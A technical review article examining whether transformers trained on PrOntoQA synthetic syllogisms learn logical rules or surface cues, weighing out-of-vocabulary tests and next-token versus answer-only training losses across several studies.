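# Do transformers learn logical rules or surface patterns? Out-of-vocabulary tests on synthetic syllogisms

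## The task: syllogisms about invented categories

A syllogism takes a general statement and a particular one and draws a conclusion from the two: all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal. Researchers who study transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, use syllogisms about invented categories to find out what a trained model has learned. A short one reads:

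> Fae is a felpus. Felpuses are not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast.

The answer is False. Fae is a felpus and felpuses are not fast, so Fae is not fast. The sentence about timpuses is irrelevant. Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) print the full version of this problem in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*. It has twenty-five sentences about gwompuses, chorpuses, zhorpuses and so on, and the proof needs two of those sentences. Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, the generator behind such problems, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*.

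A model that answers False may have made the inference, or it may have picked up a feature of the text that happened to accompany the answer False in its training examples. A score of 95% is consistent with either explanation. Invented nouns help an experimenter distinguish these, because the experimenter can change the words without changing the logic. An out-of-vocabulary test does this with words absent from training. An association learned for the word "felpus" won't help with a problem about blickets, but the inference applies to both. How much such a test proves depends on what "absent" means and which cues remain after the words change.

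### Rules and surface cues

A test measures behaviour, so it helps to define a rule by behaviour too. We can consistently replace every name in the Fae problem, so that Fae becomes Rex, felpus becomes dax, timpus becomes wug and fast becomes loud. The premises are now that Rex is a dax, daxes are not loud and each wug is loud, and the question is whether Rex is loud. The argument and its answer are unchanged. A model that applies the rule gives the same answer to both problems and to every other version made by consistent replacement.

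Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, state this formally. They divide a model's vocabulary into interchangeable tokens (for the Fae problem: Fae, felpus, timpus, fast) and tokens with a fixed identity (is, not, each, True, False). An alpha-renaming *f* is a one-to-one replacement that shuffles the interchangeable tokens among themselves and leaves the rest alone. A model *M* treats names as mere names if, for every input *x*,

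M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

Under this condition, renaming the problem and then answering it gives the same result as answering it and then renaming the answer. Renaming leaves the tokens True and False unchanged, so for a true-or-false question the condition simplifies to M(f(x)) = M(x).

*Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) introduced alpha-covariance, a score for how consistently a model answers when the names in a problem change. To compute it, researchers give the model *n* renamed versions of one problem, undo the renaming in each answer, and count the distinct answers that remain, *u*. The score is 1 − (*u* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if no two do. It suits tasks with long outputs. It is nearly useless on true-or-false questions because *u* can hardly exceed 2, so even a model that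 flips between True and False over ten renamings scores 8/9. For those questions, plain accuracy on problems with new names is more informative.

A surface cue is a feature of the text that predicts the answer in the training data without any logical inference. For example, if most training questions about being fast happened to have the answer False, a model could do well by answering False whenever a question contained "fast". Renaming "fast" to "loud" would make this shortcut fail, so a test that renames words can expose a model that relies on it.

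Some cues contain no names. For example, a model could find a premise that contains the question's adjective and answer False if that premise has a "not" and the question has none. This method ignores both Fae and felpuses, so it gives the same answer under every consistent renaming. Stability under renaming is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has learned the rule. The definition also requires the answer to change when the premises call for it. If Fae were a timpus and the rest of the problem stayed the same, the right answer would change to True.

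*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in a way that covers both halves. Each problem is written as a template with wildcards. The template for the problem about Fae would be "α is a β. βs are not γ. Each δ is γ. True or false: α is γ", with the label False. A second template opens with "α is a δ" instead and has the label True. Different wildcards must stand for different words, and none of those words may occur in the fixed part of the template. A model has learned the task if it gives the right label to every string that fits a template, including strings that the training data could never have contained.

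### How the generator works

Saparov and He wanted to study reasoning in GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two large language models from OpenAI, but existing tests used facts about the real world. A model trained on much of the internet can often retrieve such facts without reasoning. Questions about invented categories, such as the colour of wumpuses, reduce this problem because little or nothing has been written that would help the model answer them.

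Every proof in PrOntoQA rests on one inference rule:

f(a), ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) ⊢ g(a)

Read it as: *a* is an *f*; everything that is an *f* is a *g*; so *a* is a *g*. On the example this becomes

felpus(fae), ∀x (felpus(x) → ¬fast(x)) ⊢ ¬fast(fae)

where ¬ means "not". Saparov and He call the rule "Hop", and one application of it is a hop. Logicians would call it modus ponens, though strictly it packs two steps into one: apply the general statement to Fae in particular, then draw the conclusion. The only other thing a proof may do is take a given fact, such as "Fae is a felpus", as its starting point.

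The program builds a problem in this order.

1. **It makes an ontology,** a small hierarchy of categories. Saparov and He keep it linear: each category has at most one category directly beneath it, so the whole thing is a single line of between three and ten categories. A category can also carry a property, such as being fast or not being fast.
2. **It walks a proof.** It picks a category at random, declares that Fae belongs to it, and climbs the line one hop at a time until it has made the number of hops that the experimenter asked for. The last hop lands on a category or on a property.
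3. **It writes the ontology out as sentences.** The grammar is simple and allows a little variety, so that the same link may come out as "Every felpus is a terpus" or "Felpuses are terpuses". The experimenter chooses whether the sentences run from the top of the hierarchy down or from the bottom up. Bottom-up, they follow the order of the proof.
4. **It writes the question.** With probability 0.5 it asks about the conclusion itself ("True or false: Fae is not fast", answer True), and otherwise about the negation ("True or false: Fae is fast", answer False). A model that always answers True is therefore right about half the time, and 50% is the score to beat.
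5. **It adds a distractor,** a premise with no role in the proof, at a random place among the others. In the Fae problem this is "Each timpus is fast".

The program also writes out the proof sentence by sentence, so a dataset can include the reasoning or leave it out. A parser can use the same grammar to turn each sentence back into a logical formula, and Saparov and He use this to grade each step of a model's proof.

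One of their five-hop problems concerns Alex, who is a zumpus. Zumpuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses, impuses are dumpuses, and dumpuses are not hot. The question is whether Alex is hot, and the correct answer is no. The problem also includes a distractor, the statement that every yumpus is hot.

The long version of the Fae problem follows this recipe except that its hierarchy branches. A felpus is both a terpus and a quimpus, and Fae is also a kerpus. Moving up from felpus therefore requires choosing between categories, which is never necessary in the linear version.

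### Why the distractor is there

Without the distractor, the task can be solved without deduction, and Saparov and He found that InstructGPT then predicted True or False almost perfectly. The generator mentions the queried property in exactly one premise, so a model can find that premise, check it for "not", and compare it with the question. For example, if the premise is "Felpuses are not fast" and the question is "Fae is fast", this shortcut gives False. This is the nameless cue from above, and it works equally well on one-hop and five-hop problems because it doesn't require following the chain of premises.

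The distractor is a sentence that assigns the opposite property to a category outside the hierarchy. The text then contains two sentences about being fast, one with "not" and one without, so the cue supports two contradictory answers. To choose between them, a model has to connect Fae to felpuses. The distractor is inserted at a random position, so a model can't use position to identify it either.

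This is a good repair, but as Saparov and He describe the construction, it leaves another gap. The distractor's category is new and has no link to the rest of the hierarchy, so its name occurs only once, while the category in the real premise occurs at least twice. A model could pick the right sentence by favouring the noun that appears again elsewhere, without tracing a chain. In the short Fae problem, felpus occurs twice and timpus once; in the twenty-five-sentence version, the count is five to one. In Alex's problem, the yumpuses also appear only in the distractor. Whether any model relies on this cue is an open question. The cue doesn't depend on particular names, so changing the vocabulary would not expose it, but adding a sentence or two about timpuses would. Saparov and He grade the written proof as well as the final answer, which gives them some protection that an experiment recording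 only True or False lacks.

### Marcus's objection

The idea of testing networks on new words is older than transformers. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, observed that someone who hears that all gronks are bleems and all bleems are blickets can conclude that all gronks are blickets without knowing what any of them are. He argued that the popular neural networks of the day could not learn to do this. The claim mattered because some psychologists had proposed those networks as a model of the mind that did without rules and variables.

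The argument depends on a distinction between the training set and the training space. Each input can be described as a combination of feature values. A new input lies inside the training space if all its feature values occurred in training, and outside it if any did not. Marcus accepted that networks often generalise inside the space but denied that they extend a relation to items outside it.

In one simulation, Marcus trained a network to copy strings of ten binary digits. He used only even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. When he tested the network on odd numbers, it replaced the final 1 with a 0. More hidden units, more layers and different learning rates did not help. In another simulation, he trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". He then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete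 this with "blicket", but the network never did. It sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes predicted no word strongly.

The explanation lies in the training procedure, backpropagation, which adjusts each connection by an amount equal to

learning rate × error signal × activation of the unit that feeds the connection

These networks had one input unit for each word. If "blicket" never occurs in training, its unit's activation is always zero, so the weight updates are also zero and the connections leading out of the unit keep their random starting values. The output units have a similar problem. The training procedure adjusts the connections into each one independently, so learning to produce "rose" does not help the network produce "blicket". More data of the same kind does not solve this, and Marcus wrote that a network trained on 999 different words still fails on the thousandth.

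Every training example ended in 0, so Marcus considers the network's guess a perfectly reasonable induction, though people make a different one. *Relations between Variables*, a later book chapter by Marcus (2003), contrasts an algebraic rule, which applies to anything substituted for the variable, with a look-up table, which covers only its own entries. The chapter also describes experiments with seven-month-old infants. After two minutes of syllable patterns like "ga na ga", the infants looked longer when entirely new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when new syllables followed it.

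The objection applies less to the Fae problem than one might expect. Marcus's proof concerns feedforward and simple recurrent networks, which lack the attention component of a transformer. Attention passes information between positions in a text according to how well their vectors match. In principle, that is enough to link the noun in "Fae is a …" to the same noun in "… are not fast", whatever the noun is. Boix-Adserà and colleagues have proved that transformers can extend such relations to unseen symbols, given enough varied data.

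The other reason is that completing "A blicket is a …" requires a word that the network has never had to produce, whereas answering the Fae question requires only True or False, both of which occur thousands of times in training. Marcus bases his argument on functions where every new input has a new output, and says it is harder to be certain about the mechanism behind other kinds of function. By that standard, a true-or-false test with new words addresses only the half of his objection that concerns input. Tests that require the model to fill in a blank with the new word, or write a proof that mentions it, also address the half that concerns output.

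### Tokens, embeddings and weights

Marcus's networks had one unit per word, so it was clear what a new word was. For a transformer it takes some explaining.

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token. The tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, splits rarer words into pieces, so "felpus" might become "fel" and "pus". Some experimenters avoid this by writing their own vocabulary, in which each invented word is a single token.

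Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, write the embeddings as a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and reading a token amounts to picking out its row. The layers of the model then transform these vectors. At the end, the model compares the final vector *h* with another vector for each entry *v*, the unembedding *u*ᵥ:

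score of v = h · uᵥ

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Many models, including Google's Gemma 3, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. On the Fae problem, the model uses the embeddings of felpus and fast to read the premises, and the unembeddings of True and False to choose between those answers. If it has to write "Fae is a felpus" in a proof, it also uses the unembedding of felpus.

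An unseen token is an entry in the vocabulary that never occurred in training. It has a row in the embedding table, but training included no examples from which the model could learn its use. A word with no entry has no representation in a fixed embedding table, as Işık and Li point out, so experimenters who want to test unseen tokens must reserve some vocabulary entries before training. Lazić and colleagues reserve 100.

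All these vectors are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers questions. The premises of a PrOntoQA problem are in the prompt and change from one problem to the next. Felpuses are slow in this problem but may be fast in another, so the same question can have different answers, as Lin and colleagues note. Memorising that Fae is not fast therefore doesn't help a model in general.

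Some other reasoning tasks require the model to recall facts from its weights. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) uses an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and the model learns 40,000 facts about it during training. A test question names an entity and two relations, as in "the employer of the sister of X". The prompt does not mention the sister, so the model must recall who she is and then recall her employer. A longer PrOntoQA problem also takes two hops, but its premises are in the prompt. An entirely new entity would not work as a test in the artificial world, because the weights would hold no facts about it. The held-out questions instead require the model to combine facts that it has only learned separately. When the premises are in the prompt, a new word such as "blicket" is a fair test, because the prompt contains everything the model needs to know about blickets.

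Researchers call these two sources of an answer in-context and in-weights learning, and Lazić and colleagues trace part of transformers' sensitivity to wording to the use of in-weights knowledge where the answer should come from the context. Invented nouns avoid this problem for a model like GPT-3, which has plenty of knowledge about cats and little about felpuses, but not for a small model trained from scratch on PrOntoQA itself. Lin and colleagues use 500,000 training problems per experiment. After that many examples, "felpus" is a familiar word with its own learned associations, so the test needs new words.

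### Five degrees of novelty

Researchers describe quite different tests as generalisation to something new. The Fae problem shows how the tests differ. Suppose training covered one-hop problems about felpuses and timpuses, and the tokenizer splits those words into "fel", "tim" and "pus".

| What is new | The problem with that change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Fae is a timpus. Felpuses are not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast. | True |
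| A word made of known pieces | Fae is a timfel. Every timfel is not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast. | False |
| An unseen token | Fae is a blicket. Every blicket is not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast. ("Blicket" is one reserved vocabulary entry.) | False |
| A longer proof | Fae is a bompus. Each bompus is a felpus. Felpuses are not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast. | False |
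| A new inference rule | Each bompus is a felpus. Felpuses are not fast. True or false: every bompus is not fast. | True |

The rows of the table are only loosely ordered, because the changes do not form a single scale of difficulty. Success on one row does not guarantee success on any row above or below it.

The mildest change is to ask a new question using words the model saw in training. This detects memorisation of the training problems but little else, because the model can still use every cue tied to a word.

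When new words are made of known tokens, a model has a trained vector for every token it reads. Lazić and colleagues ran a small experiment with such words in propositional logic, using statements such as "if A then B". Their tokens were the 26 letters, and their symbols were made-up words of up to *n* letters, with *n* between two and five. They held out half of the words for testing. The models did well on new words of familiar lengths, but accuracy fell on words just one letter longer than any in training, partly because the models cut those words short. A model may therefore fail on new words because of their spelling rather than the logic.

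The number of unseen tokens in a problem matters. If "blicket" is the only one, a model can get by with treating it as "the strange one". If "fast" and "timpus" are replaced as well, the model has to tell apart several tokens it has learned nothing about. Lazić and colleagues therefore test the two situations separately. Lin and colleagues define their out-of-vocabulary set by the two words in a question of the form "A is B?", neither of which can have appeared in training. In the Fae question, those words are "Fae" and "fast". The definition sets no condition on "felpus", the word that connects them, and because it is stated in terms of words, it leaves open whether the pieces of those words were familiar.

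A longer proof uses the same words and rule but requires applying the rule twice. It is harder because the prompt doesn't state that Fae is a felpus, so the model has to derive this conclusion before using it as a premise for the next hop.

The new rule in the last row joins two general statements into a third:

∀x (f(x) → g(x)), ∀x (g(x) → h(x)) ⊢ ∀x (f(x) → h(x))

Hops cannot produce it, because each hop has to start from an individual like Fae. Saparov and He call such a step "broadly valid", meaning that it is logically sound but needs a rule that the reference proofs do not use. This is the only extra rule they check for, but there are others. For example, "Fae is fast" and "Felpuses are not fast" together imply that Fae is not a felpus, which uses the general statement in the opposite direction.

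New combinations of known operations fall somewhere between a new question and a new rule. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), models usually handled logical operators in combinations that had not occurred in training. Standard transformers failed, though, when the missing combination put "not" in front of another operator, even in the simplest formulas. One experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) used chains of two operations on six-bit numbers, drawn from seven operations, and withheld one of the 49 possible pairs from training. Despite the paper's title, only the pair was new in that experiment, since each operation still occurred in other pairs. Swapping the operation symbols for arbitrary letters left accuracy about the same on three of the four pairs examined closely and raised it by 10.6 points on the other,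 a difference small enough to be run-to-run variation. This is expected, because the model learned all its embeddings from scratch and the symbols had no meaning in it before training.

Tests can also combine these changes, which can be much harder than either change alone. Lin and colleagues first tried new words on two-hop problems. Both training methods they were comparing did poorly, and they went back to one hop.

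## The out-of-vocabulary experiment: loss on every token against loss on the answer

Lin and colleagues tested whether a developer with half a million solved problems should train a model to predict the whole text of each problem or only the answer. On PrOntoQA, training on the whole text worked better, including on questions with words absent from training. This is unexpected because nobody can tell from "Fae is a" which invented category comes next, so practice at predicting it seems wasted.

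### Two losses on the same text

As a transformer reads a training example, it gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit the text, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. For a single token, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and 0.69 if it gave True and False 50% each, whichever is correct.

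Take an example of *n* tokens, x₁ to xₙ, with the answer last. All-token training, usually called next-token prediction or NTP, averages the loss over the example:

L_NTP = −(1/n) [log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Answer-only training keeps the last term and drops the rest:

L_CTP = −log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Lin and colleagues call this critical token prediction (CTP), where the critical token is the answer. They put a separator on each side of the answer and count only the loss between the separators.

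The model reads every premise under both methods, and both losses include the answer. All-token training adds loss terms for the rest of the text. The table shows these terms for the short Fae problem, treating each word as one token and ignoring punctuation.

| Text | All-token training scores | Answer-only training scores | What helps to predict these words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a felpus. | is, a, felpus | nothing | Grammar predicts "is" and "a". The category is a guess. |
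| Felpuses are not fast. | Felpuses, are, not, fast | nothing | Grammar predicts "are". The "not" and the adjective are guesses. |
| Each timpus is fast. | Each, timpus, is, fast | nothing | Grammar predicts "is". The distractor's category is a guess. |
| True or false: Fae is fast. | True, or, false, Fae, is, fast | nothing | The opening never changes. "Fae" is the only name in the premises, and "fast" is the only adjective that occurs in two of them. |
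| False | False | False | The inference, or a cue that stands in for it. |

In this example, all-token training computes the loss on eighteen words and answer-only training computes it on one. Lin and colleagues describe everything except the answer term as noise. That description fits the words a model can only guess, but it fits the question less well, because a model that looks back at the premises can predict the question's name and adjective.

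In the twenty-five-sentence version of the problem, the answer is one word out of 105. Twelve of the premises end in an adjective. If each adjective were chosen at random from ten, those twelve words would add about 28 to the sum inside the brackets no matter how good the model became, while guessing the answer at random would add only 0.69. A model trained on all tokens can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning the grammar and word frequencies, but very little by getting the answer right, so we could reasonably expect it to neglect the answer.

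CTP changes which words of a given text count towards the loss, while chain-of-thought training adds written reasoning to the text. The training text here gives the premises, then the question, then the answer. Lin and colleagues leave out the proof that Saparov and He's generator can supply ("Fae is a felpus. Felpuses are not fast. Fae is not fast."), so the model has to go straight from the question to True or False. An experimenter could put the proof back and still use either loss. All-token training would score the proof sentences, and answer-only training would ignore them.

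### The models

The PrOntoQA experiments use GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in its version with about 125 million parameters. It has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer and embeddings of 768 numbers. Lin and colleagues started from random weights because OpenAI had trained the published ones by next-token prediction, so starting from them would have made the comparison unfair.

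They also turned off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. They reasoned that dropout improves generalisation by itself and would blur the effect of the loss. Turning it off makes the comparison of the two losses cleaner, but it also leaves answer-only training without the usual protection against overfitting, and some of its failures below look like overfitting. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain with dropout on.

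They used 500,000 problems for training and 5,000 for validation or testing in the original, cloze and reversed versions of the task. They do not give the sizes for the out-of-vocabulary version.

### Results with familiar words

On the original task, answer-only training improved quickly, then stuck at around 80%. All-token training was slower but eventually reached 100%. Lin and colleagues liken its late climb to grokking, a jump in accuracy after a long stretch with little improvement. Elsewhere they describe this dataset as two-hop, so the model had to combine two general statements with a fact about Fae.

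The model trained only on the answer still got a fifth of the answers wrong when all the words in the test were familiar, so its trouble on PrOntoQA did not begin with new vocabulary. Simply memorising questions is unlikely to explain these errors, since the same question has different answers in different problems.

The cloze version replaces the true-or-false question with a blank, "Fae is …", and the model has to supply the adjective. The gap between the methods widened, though the text gives no figures. It would widen somewhat even if the models reasoned as well as before, because blanks are harder to guess. A model that works out 60% of the problems and guesses the rest would score 80% on true-or-false questions, since half of its guesses would be right. The long Fae problem mentions eleven different adjectives, so a guess among them would be right about 9% of the time, and the same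 model would score about 64% on blanks. It would then trail a model that solves every problem by 36 points instead of 20.

The printed example of a cloze question is also wrong. It completes "Fae is …" with "fast", although Fae is a felpus and felpuses are not fast. A correct answer would be "earthy", because Fae is also a kerpus and every kerpus is earthy. The error is probably in the illustration and not in the data.

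For the reversed test, Lin and colleagues arranged the training set so that a given question always had the same answer. For example, every training problem that asked whether Fae is fast might have premises that made the answer False. A separate test set contained the same questions, but with premises that made the opposite answer correct. A model that has memorised the answer to each question gets every training problem right and every reversed problem wrong, while a model that follows the premises gets both right. An ordinary validation set wouldn't reveal the difference, because its questions have the same answers as in training.

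With answer-only training, the model scored close to 100% on the reversed problems early on, but its accuracy fell as it memorised the question-answer pairs. With all-token training, accuracy stayed close to 100% for much longer. Lin and colleagues do not say in the text how far accuracy fell with answer-only training. A score well below 50% would be direct evidence that the model was using the memorised pairs.

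Early in answer-only training, the model scored near 100% on the reversed set, which it could not have done by remembering questions. It must have been using the premises, either by making the inference or through a cue that involves no names, such as the noun-counting cue, which the distractor does not rule out. Answer-only training therefore found a method that survives reversal, then lost it when the training data allowed an easier one. This fits badly with the idea that answer-only training can't get beyond surface patterns. It also makes the 80% plateau on the original task harder to explain, since both datasets are two-hop and the original has no fixed pairs to memorise. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch.

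### Changing the starting point

Two further experiments suggest that the starting weights matter as much as the loss. In one, Lin and colleagues first trained a model only on the terms they call noise, meaning the premises and the question, and then switched to the answer-only loss. Test accuracy on PrOntoQA reached 100%, compared with about 80% with the answer-only loss from the start. In the other, they started from the published GPT-2 weights, and the model learned the two-hop task much faster with answer-only training than with all-token training. They therefore recommend next-token prediction for pretraining and CTP for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a particular task). So the advantage of all-token training on PrOntoQA applies to models trained from scratch.

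They also tested how well the two-hop models transferred to ProsQA, a related dataset whose questions offer two options ("Fae is fast or shy?"). Both models received the same answer-only fine-tuning, at a low learning rate so that the change would be gradual. The model first trained on all tokens got some ProsQA questions right from the start and stayed ahead, but it lost more accuracy on the original questions. Some of its new errors were in the format of the answer. For example, it might reply "shy" to a true-or-false question about whether Rex is shy. The other model still answered True or False but sometimes chose the wrong one.

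The first model's early lead on ProsQA could come from practice at producing adjectives, without any better grasp of the logic. ProsQA answers are adjectives, which the first model had long practised producing during all-token training, whereas the second had only practised producing True and False. Lin and colleagues interpret the lead as a sign of better transfer.

### Results with new words

Lin and colleagues first tried the out-of-vocabulary test on two-hop problems, but both training methods struggled, and the paper gives no scores for that attempt. They then used one-hop problems, on which models scored nearly 100% with all-token training and about 70% with answer-only training. They infer that surface patterns influence answer-only training, whereas all-token training "effectively captures the underlying reasoning rules".

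The two-hop failure weakens the claim about all-token training. With familiar words, all-token training had reached 100% on two-hop problems. A model that has learned the hop as a rule for any name should be able to apply it twice to new names too. Either the trained model's two-hop method depended on particular words, or the new tokens caused problems unrelated to logic. Either way, the evidence for a rule that works on new words is limited to a single hop.

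The claim about answer-only training lacks a baseline. If a model depends on particular words, its score should drop when those words are replaced with new ones, but Lin and colleagues report the one-hop score only for new words. If the model trained only on answers scored 100% on one-hop problems with familiar words, new vocabulary lowered its score by 30 points, which is strong evidence that it learned patterns tied to particular words. If it scored 80%, as on the original task, new vocabulary lowered its score by only 10 points, and most of its errors have some other cause. Cues that contain no names can also produce a score like 70%.

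What the test shows also depends on what was new in it. Lin and colleagues say in the main text that the test queries do not appear in the training set. "Query" could mean the whole question, in which case training might include many questions about Fae and many about being fast, as long as it never included "Fae is fast". The test would then rule out memorised question-answer pairs, but a model could still use what it had learned to associate with each word separately.

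The appendix has the stricter definition, under which both words in the question must be absent from training. A suitable problem would be:

> Rex is a felpus. Felpuses are not loud. Each timpus is loud. True or false: Rex is loud.

Here "Rex" and "loud" are both new, so an association with "Fae" or "fast" doesn't help. This reading is better because it is stated more exactly and matches the name of the test. The nouns that connect the premises may still be familiar.

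Lin and colleagues do not say how their tokenizer handles PrOntoQA words, though they mention that it splits numbers into digits in a separate addition experiment. GPT-2's standard tokenizer has about 50,000 entries and can break any string into known pieces. If they used it, the new words in a single test could be tokenized in quite different ways. PrOntoQA's properties are ordinary English adjectives, and "loud" is probably a single entry, so it would be an unseen token. An unusual name would more likely break into pieces, some of them familiar from other words.

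A score near 100% would be impressive if the model had to handle unseen tokens, and less so if the new words were made of familiar pieces. The paper does not include enough detail to tell which case the test measured.

### How firm the numbers are

Lin and colleagues report all the PrOntoQA results as training curves, with rounded figures in the text and no table of scores. They report three runs with error bars for one experiment, a synthetic task in which the model shifts numbers up or down, but they don't say how many runs they did for PrOntoQA. The choice of test questions is a minor source of uncertainty. It would move a score of 70% by little more than one point in either direction with 5,000 questions, and by about four points with 500. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because two models that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different methods.

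Their other experiments offer some support. They report that all-token training generally did better than answer-only training on nine more reasoning datasets. On RobustLR, which varies the logical form of its problems, answer-only training stayed at chance while all-token training learned part of the task. The advantage largely disappeared on text classification. The two methods were about equal on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and answer-only training learned slightly faster on DBpedia, which involves sorting short descriptions into categories. A pattern across that many datasets is unlikely to come from one lucky run. However, only the PrOntoQA experiment tests words absent from training, so the other datasets don't directly support the 70% figure.

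Lin and colleagues posted the paper on 4 February 2025 and revised it on 20 February without changing the abstract. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the PrOntoQA comparison since. The closest experiment compared the same two losses on another synthetic task and got the opposite result.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models on single facts, such as who Ann's sister is and who employs her, and on sentences that combine two of them ("Ann's sister's employer is …"). Their artificial world has two separate groups of 500 entities. Training included single facts about both groups but combined sentences about only one, and the test used combinations from the other. The test words were therefore all familiar, but the model had to link two facts through entities that had not served as links in training, and it had to recall both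 facts from its weights.

A standard eight-layer transformer never got more than 1.2% of these questions right with either loss. Zhang and Chen therefore built models that run the same layers twice and pass the intermediate entity (the sister) to the second run as a token embedding. They trained one variant six times with each loss. Accuracy averaged over the last 500 of 3,000 passes through the data was 96% to 100% with answer-only training and 14% to 86% with all-token training. Four of the six all-token runs peaked at 89% or more before declining.

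Another variant shows how extra terms in the loss can do harm. After reading "Ann's sister's", the model has to work out who the sister is, but all-token training also scores its prediction of the next word, "employer", at that position. Accuracy for this variant never got above about 1% with all-token training. When Zhang and Chen removed only that target, peak accuracy rose to between 81% and 98%, although accuracy later fell to 13% or less.

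This doesn't contradict the PrOntoQA result, because Fae's problem supplies its facts in the prompt, while Zhang and Chen's models rely on memorised facts, and the architectures also differ. But it does show that scoring every token doesn't always favour the rule over the shortcut. Results can also vary widely between runs. The all-token models that finished at 14% and 86% differed only in their random seeds, and that spread is more than twice the gap between 70% and 100% on which the out-of-vocabulary claim is based.

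## Why scoring every token could help

Training on every token helped with Fae's problem but hurt performance in Zhang and Chen's world of memorised facts, so its effect must depend on what the extra tokens are. Lin and colleagues think the benefit comes from tokens that the model can't predict, which act as noise and keep it from overfitting. Alternatively, learning to predict the predictable tokens may teach the model operations that the inference also needs. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations, and both could be partly right.

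### Unpredictable tokens as noise

Many techniques that improve generalisation add randomness to training, such as dropout and computing each update from a small random batch of examples. Lin and colleagues suggest that the premises of a PrOntoQA problem have a similar effect under all-token training. The model can't predict the next category, so each example pushes its weights in a partly random direction. This makes it harder for training to settle on a solution that depends on coincidences in the data.

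One might expect random targets to drown out the answer. A short calculation shows why they need not. Suppose *K* words are equally likely to come next, and the model already gives each of them probability 1/*K*. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's score is 1/*K* − 1 if that word comes next and 1/*K* if it doesn't. The average over many examples is

(1/K)(1/K − 1) + (1 − 1/K)(1/K) = 0

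Each example still moves the weights, but the movements cancel out in the long run. The answer depends on the premises, so its gradients keep pushing the weights in a consistent direction until the model can predict it.

### The anchor function

The best evidence for the noise account comes from a synthetic task called the anchor function. Each example is a row of numbers between 20 and 100 with two letters side by side somewhere in it. The letters are operations on the number just before them: A adds 5, B adds 1, C subtracts 2 and D subtracts 8. All the other numbers are irrelevant. For example, the row

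56, 74, 65, D, C, 89, 84, 41, 34

has the answer 55, because 65 − 8 − 2 = 55.

Four letters make sixteen ordered pairs. Lin and colleagues left DC out of training and deliberately mislabeled CD as subtracting 6 instead of 10. They then tested the model on DC. The table shows the answers when the number before the letters is 65.

| Pair | In training? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CC | yes | 65 − 2 − 2 = 61 |
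| DD | yes | 65 − 8 − 8 = 49 |
| CD | yes, with the wrong label | 59 |
| DC | no | 55 if the model composes C and D; 59 if it copies the exception |

The training data are enough to work out what each letter does. CC subtracts 4, so C subtracts 2, and DD subtracts 16, so D subtracts 8. With a standard scale for the random starting weights, the models trained only on answers tended to copy the exception, while the models trained on every token composed the two operations. The tendency to compose grew stronger as Lin and colleagues increased the depth from three layers to eight. They ran each setting three times and turned off weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, so that it wouldn't affect the comparison.

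Lin and colleagues call 55 the reasoning solution and 59 the non-reasoning one. The second label is a little unfair, because the training data also support 59. Addition gives the same result in either order, so AB and BA have the same answer, as do the four other pairs of letters that occur in both orders in training. A model that ignores order gets all fifteen training pairs right, including CD, whereas a model that composes has to treat CD as an exception. The experiment therefore measures which of two reasonable generalisations a training method favours, and composing needs fewer separate facts.

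Still, this result is hard to explain without something like the noise account. Scoring the numbers changed the solution even though they are random, which leaves the model almost nothing in the row to learn to predict apart from the layout (two letters, always together).

Lin and colleagues also tracked the gradients on a version of the task without the wrong label. Before the model learned to answer, the gradient from a random number shrank relative to the gradient from the answer. They describe an early stage, in which the model learns how often each token occurs, and a later one, in which it learns the operations. This fits the calculation above, but it casts some doubt on the idea that noise steers the model towards the rule, because the noise has mostly faded by the time the model learns the rule. The benefit may instead come from the weights the model has at the end of the early stage.

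### Flatness, shifted embeddings and wrong sums

If noise regularises training, the trained models should tolerate disturbance better. Lin and colleagues tested this by moving all the weights of a trained model in a random direction, by a distance proportional to their overall size, and measuring how much the loss rose. A small rise means the model sits in a flat region of the loss, which researchers often associate with good generalisation. On the anchor function, all-token training gave clearly flatter solutions. The difference was much less clear on the reversed version of PrOntoQA and on PARARULE Plus, a dataset of rules about animals. Lin and colleagues point out that the measure favours answer-only training on these tasks, because a model trained that way only has to choose between True and False, while a model trained on all tokens has to rank a whole vocabulary. This objection is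 fair, but it also means we can learn little about PrOntoQA from flatness.

A second test added to every embedding a random vector with entries between −α/√(Sd) and α/√(Sd), where *S* is the length of the text, *d* the size of the embedding and α the strength of the noise. Models trained on every token kept more of their accuracy on all three tasks, including PrOntoQA. This doesn't show that they would handle new words, because the vector for "blicket" isn't a slightly shifted copy of the vector for "felpus".

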